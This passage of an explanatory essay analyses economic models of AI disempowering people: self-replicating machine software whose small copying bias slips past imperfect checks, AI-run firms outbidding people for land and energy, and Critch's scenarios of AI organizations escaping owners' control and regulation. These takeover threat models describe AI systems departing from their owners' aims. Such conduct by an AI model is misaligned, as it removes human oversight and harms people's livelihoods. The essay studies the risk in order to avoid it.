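Each machine turns electricity into output and is used up in the process. Its software puts the first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods, and it installs a copy of itself on every new machine. People can't edit the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets. The total supply of electricity is fixed. With H machines,

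consumption = F(H) − H

where F(H) is what the machines produce together, and H is the number that have to be replaced.

Suppose H machines sharing a fixed supply of electricity produce F(H) = H ÷ (0.25 + 0.0025H) units. A hundred machines then produce 200 units, of which 100 replace the old machines and 100 go to consumers. No other number of machines leaves more for people. Three hundred machines sharing the same electricity produce only 300 units, all of which go into replacing the machines, leaving none for people.

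Suppose a copying error gives one machine in a thousand software that makes 1.1 copies of itself instead of one. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get the same electricity and outnumber the originals after about 73 generations. Machines that make even more copies can then spread in the same way, until production of consumer goods stops.

Prices can keep competition from pushing human interests out if buyers understand the software perfectly. A machine that makes too many copies of itself would then sell for nothing, as would its copies, so no firm would buy enough electricity for it to spread. But Ely and Szentes prove that this protection fails if buyers' measure of how many copies a machine makes is even slightly imperfect. In the only stable outcome, machines then make nothing but machines, and the price of electricity is zero, so people earn nothing by owning it.

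The protection fails because buyers rarely detect very small deviations. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points either way, with errors near that limit much rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies might get a suspiciously high reading only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves an average of

1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

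copies, so it still spreads. But it would need about 1,400 generations to go from one machine in a thousand to half of them. If the measure were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading machines would take roughly a hundred times as long. The theorem establishes which way the economy drifts, and the drift could be slow enough for people to notice the missing goods and change the rules.

The proof also assumes that errors become steadily rarer as they approach the limit. If all errors up to 10 points were equally likely, the same machine would fail the check 5 percent of the time. If buyers scrapped the copies as before, it would leave only 0.96 copies on average and die out.

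The model leaves out government inspections and other uses for electricity. If households wanted power for heating, it would have a price, and a firm that made only worthless machines probably couldn't pay that price. The model is more useful as a warning about AI systems that help to build or train their successors. Ely and Szentes mention that developers already use AI to train AI, so a small bias could pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing.

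### Competing for land and energy

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on, because other customers pay more. Some things, such as virtual worlds or mood-altering drugs, could still be cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

Competition for farmland shows how human interests could be pushed out. If a farmer can pay €300 a year to rent a hectare and a solar company offers €3,000, landlords will rent to the solar company. As fields disappear, food prices will rise until the remaining farmers can match the offer. Farming stops only if people can't pay those prices. If each person needs the crops from a fifth of a hectare, the rent included in their food rises from €60 to €600 a year. Someone with no income beyond a small fixed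 pension might go hungry.

But a person who owns a fifth of a hectare also receives €600 in rent, so they can still buy the same food. This holds at any rent, so people who own as much land as they use can still afford food when bids rise. Few city dwellers own that much, but a government could give everyone a share of land rents, or an energy quota like the one Ikeuchi suggests.

This protection depends on how secure people's property rights are. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that competition from AI might leave people too weak to defend those rights. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose their rights by law. People come to see robots as friends, and more and more governments grant robots legal rights.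 Some ban the ownership of intelligent robots as a form of slavery. Robots then become the main workers, consumers and voters, and solar panels replace crops until most people starve.

In this scenario most people no longer own the machines, so the shareholder objection does not apply. But the scenario depends on legislators in many countries agreeing to give up control, and Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction.

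### Whether governments would step in

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, expect governments to neglect people they no longer need as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They say the need for educated workers led even autocratic governments to invest in schools, which helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. But Norway's use of its oil wealth shows that such neglect isn't inevitable.

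Voters could demand taxes on automated firms, and modest taxes need not make a country uncompetitive. The calculation in the table of owners also applies to countries. If a country taxes 5 percent of its machines' returns to support its people, while its rivals tax nothing, it keeps 89 percent of its relative position after tenfold growth. Banning automation would reduce its relative position far more.

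Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Once people live on government payments, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a good reason to protect voting rights before wages fall. It is a weaker reason to expect the payments to stop while recipients can vote, as pensioners can.

Governments might also compete to attract automated firms. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter ones have to relax their rules or lose importance. Lawsuits don't help, because American competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people want to shut the firms down, governments can do so only by going to war with them and with everyone who depends on them.

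A few large economies could probably prevent much of this if they agreed on common rules, since firms need access to their markets and resources. The leaders of these economies would also need food and oxygen, so they would have a strong reason to act if they saw the danger coming. They would have less reason to act against relative disempowerment, because GDP would be rising and most people might feel better off.

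Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest limiting which assets AI systems can own, but expect such limits to work only temporarily, because firms gain more from evading a rule when it costs them more. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

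### A slow, lawful transition and a sudden one

Critch also tells a fast version of the story, in which automated organizations start by brokering business deals. Within six months they are building mines and factories. They give people free houses and food, so hardly anyone objects. In the second year, they cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five others a day. If none of them ran out of materials, one factory would become 60 million in ten days, which is much faster than anything in Binder's calculation.

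The two kinds of transition depend on different premises.

| Premise | Slow, lawful transition | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated firms outcompete those that wait for people | Needed in most industries | Needed only until AI systems control enough money and equipment |
| Automated firms trade mostly with each other | Needed, with enough closure to do without people | Closure needed, but one organization could own everything |
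| Human wages and spending shrink | Needed, and most people must also lack income from profits or transfers | Not needed |
| Land and energy go to the highest bidder | Needed for absolute disempowerment | Not needed if AI systems can take them |
| Governments have less reason to listen | Needed, probably for decades | Not needed if governments react too slowly |
| AI systems depart from their owners' aims | Not needed if a few owners neglect everyone else | Needed, unless people are deliberately seizing control |

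A slow transition gives people many chances to intervene. If each of the five economic premises had an independent 80 percent chance of coming true, all five would come true only 33 percent of the time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the premises are not independent, because firms that grow rich can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow richer. Such dependence makes the combined chance higher than 33 percent. They cite the tobacco industry's long campaign as an example of this influence, though tobacco companies eventually faced heavy taxes and advertising bans.

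Critch is much more pessimistic. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and the production web stories include no calculation to support it. On that timetable, automated firms would have only about 15 years to replace most workers, escape their owners' control and outlast every government's attempts to regulate them.
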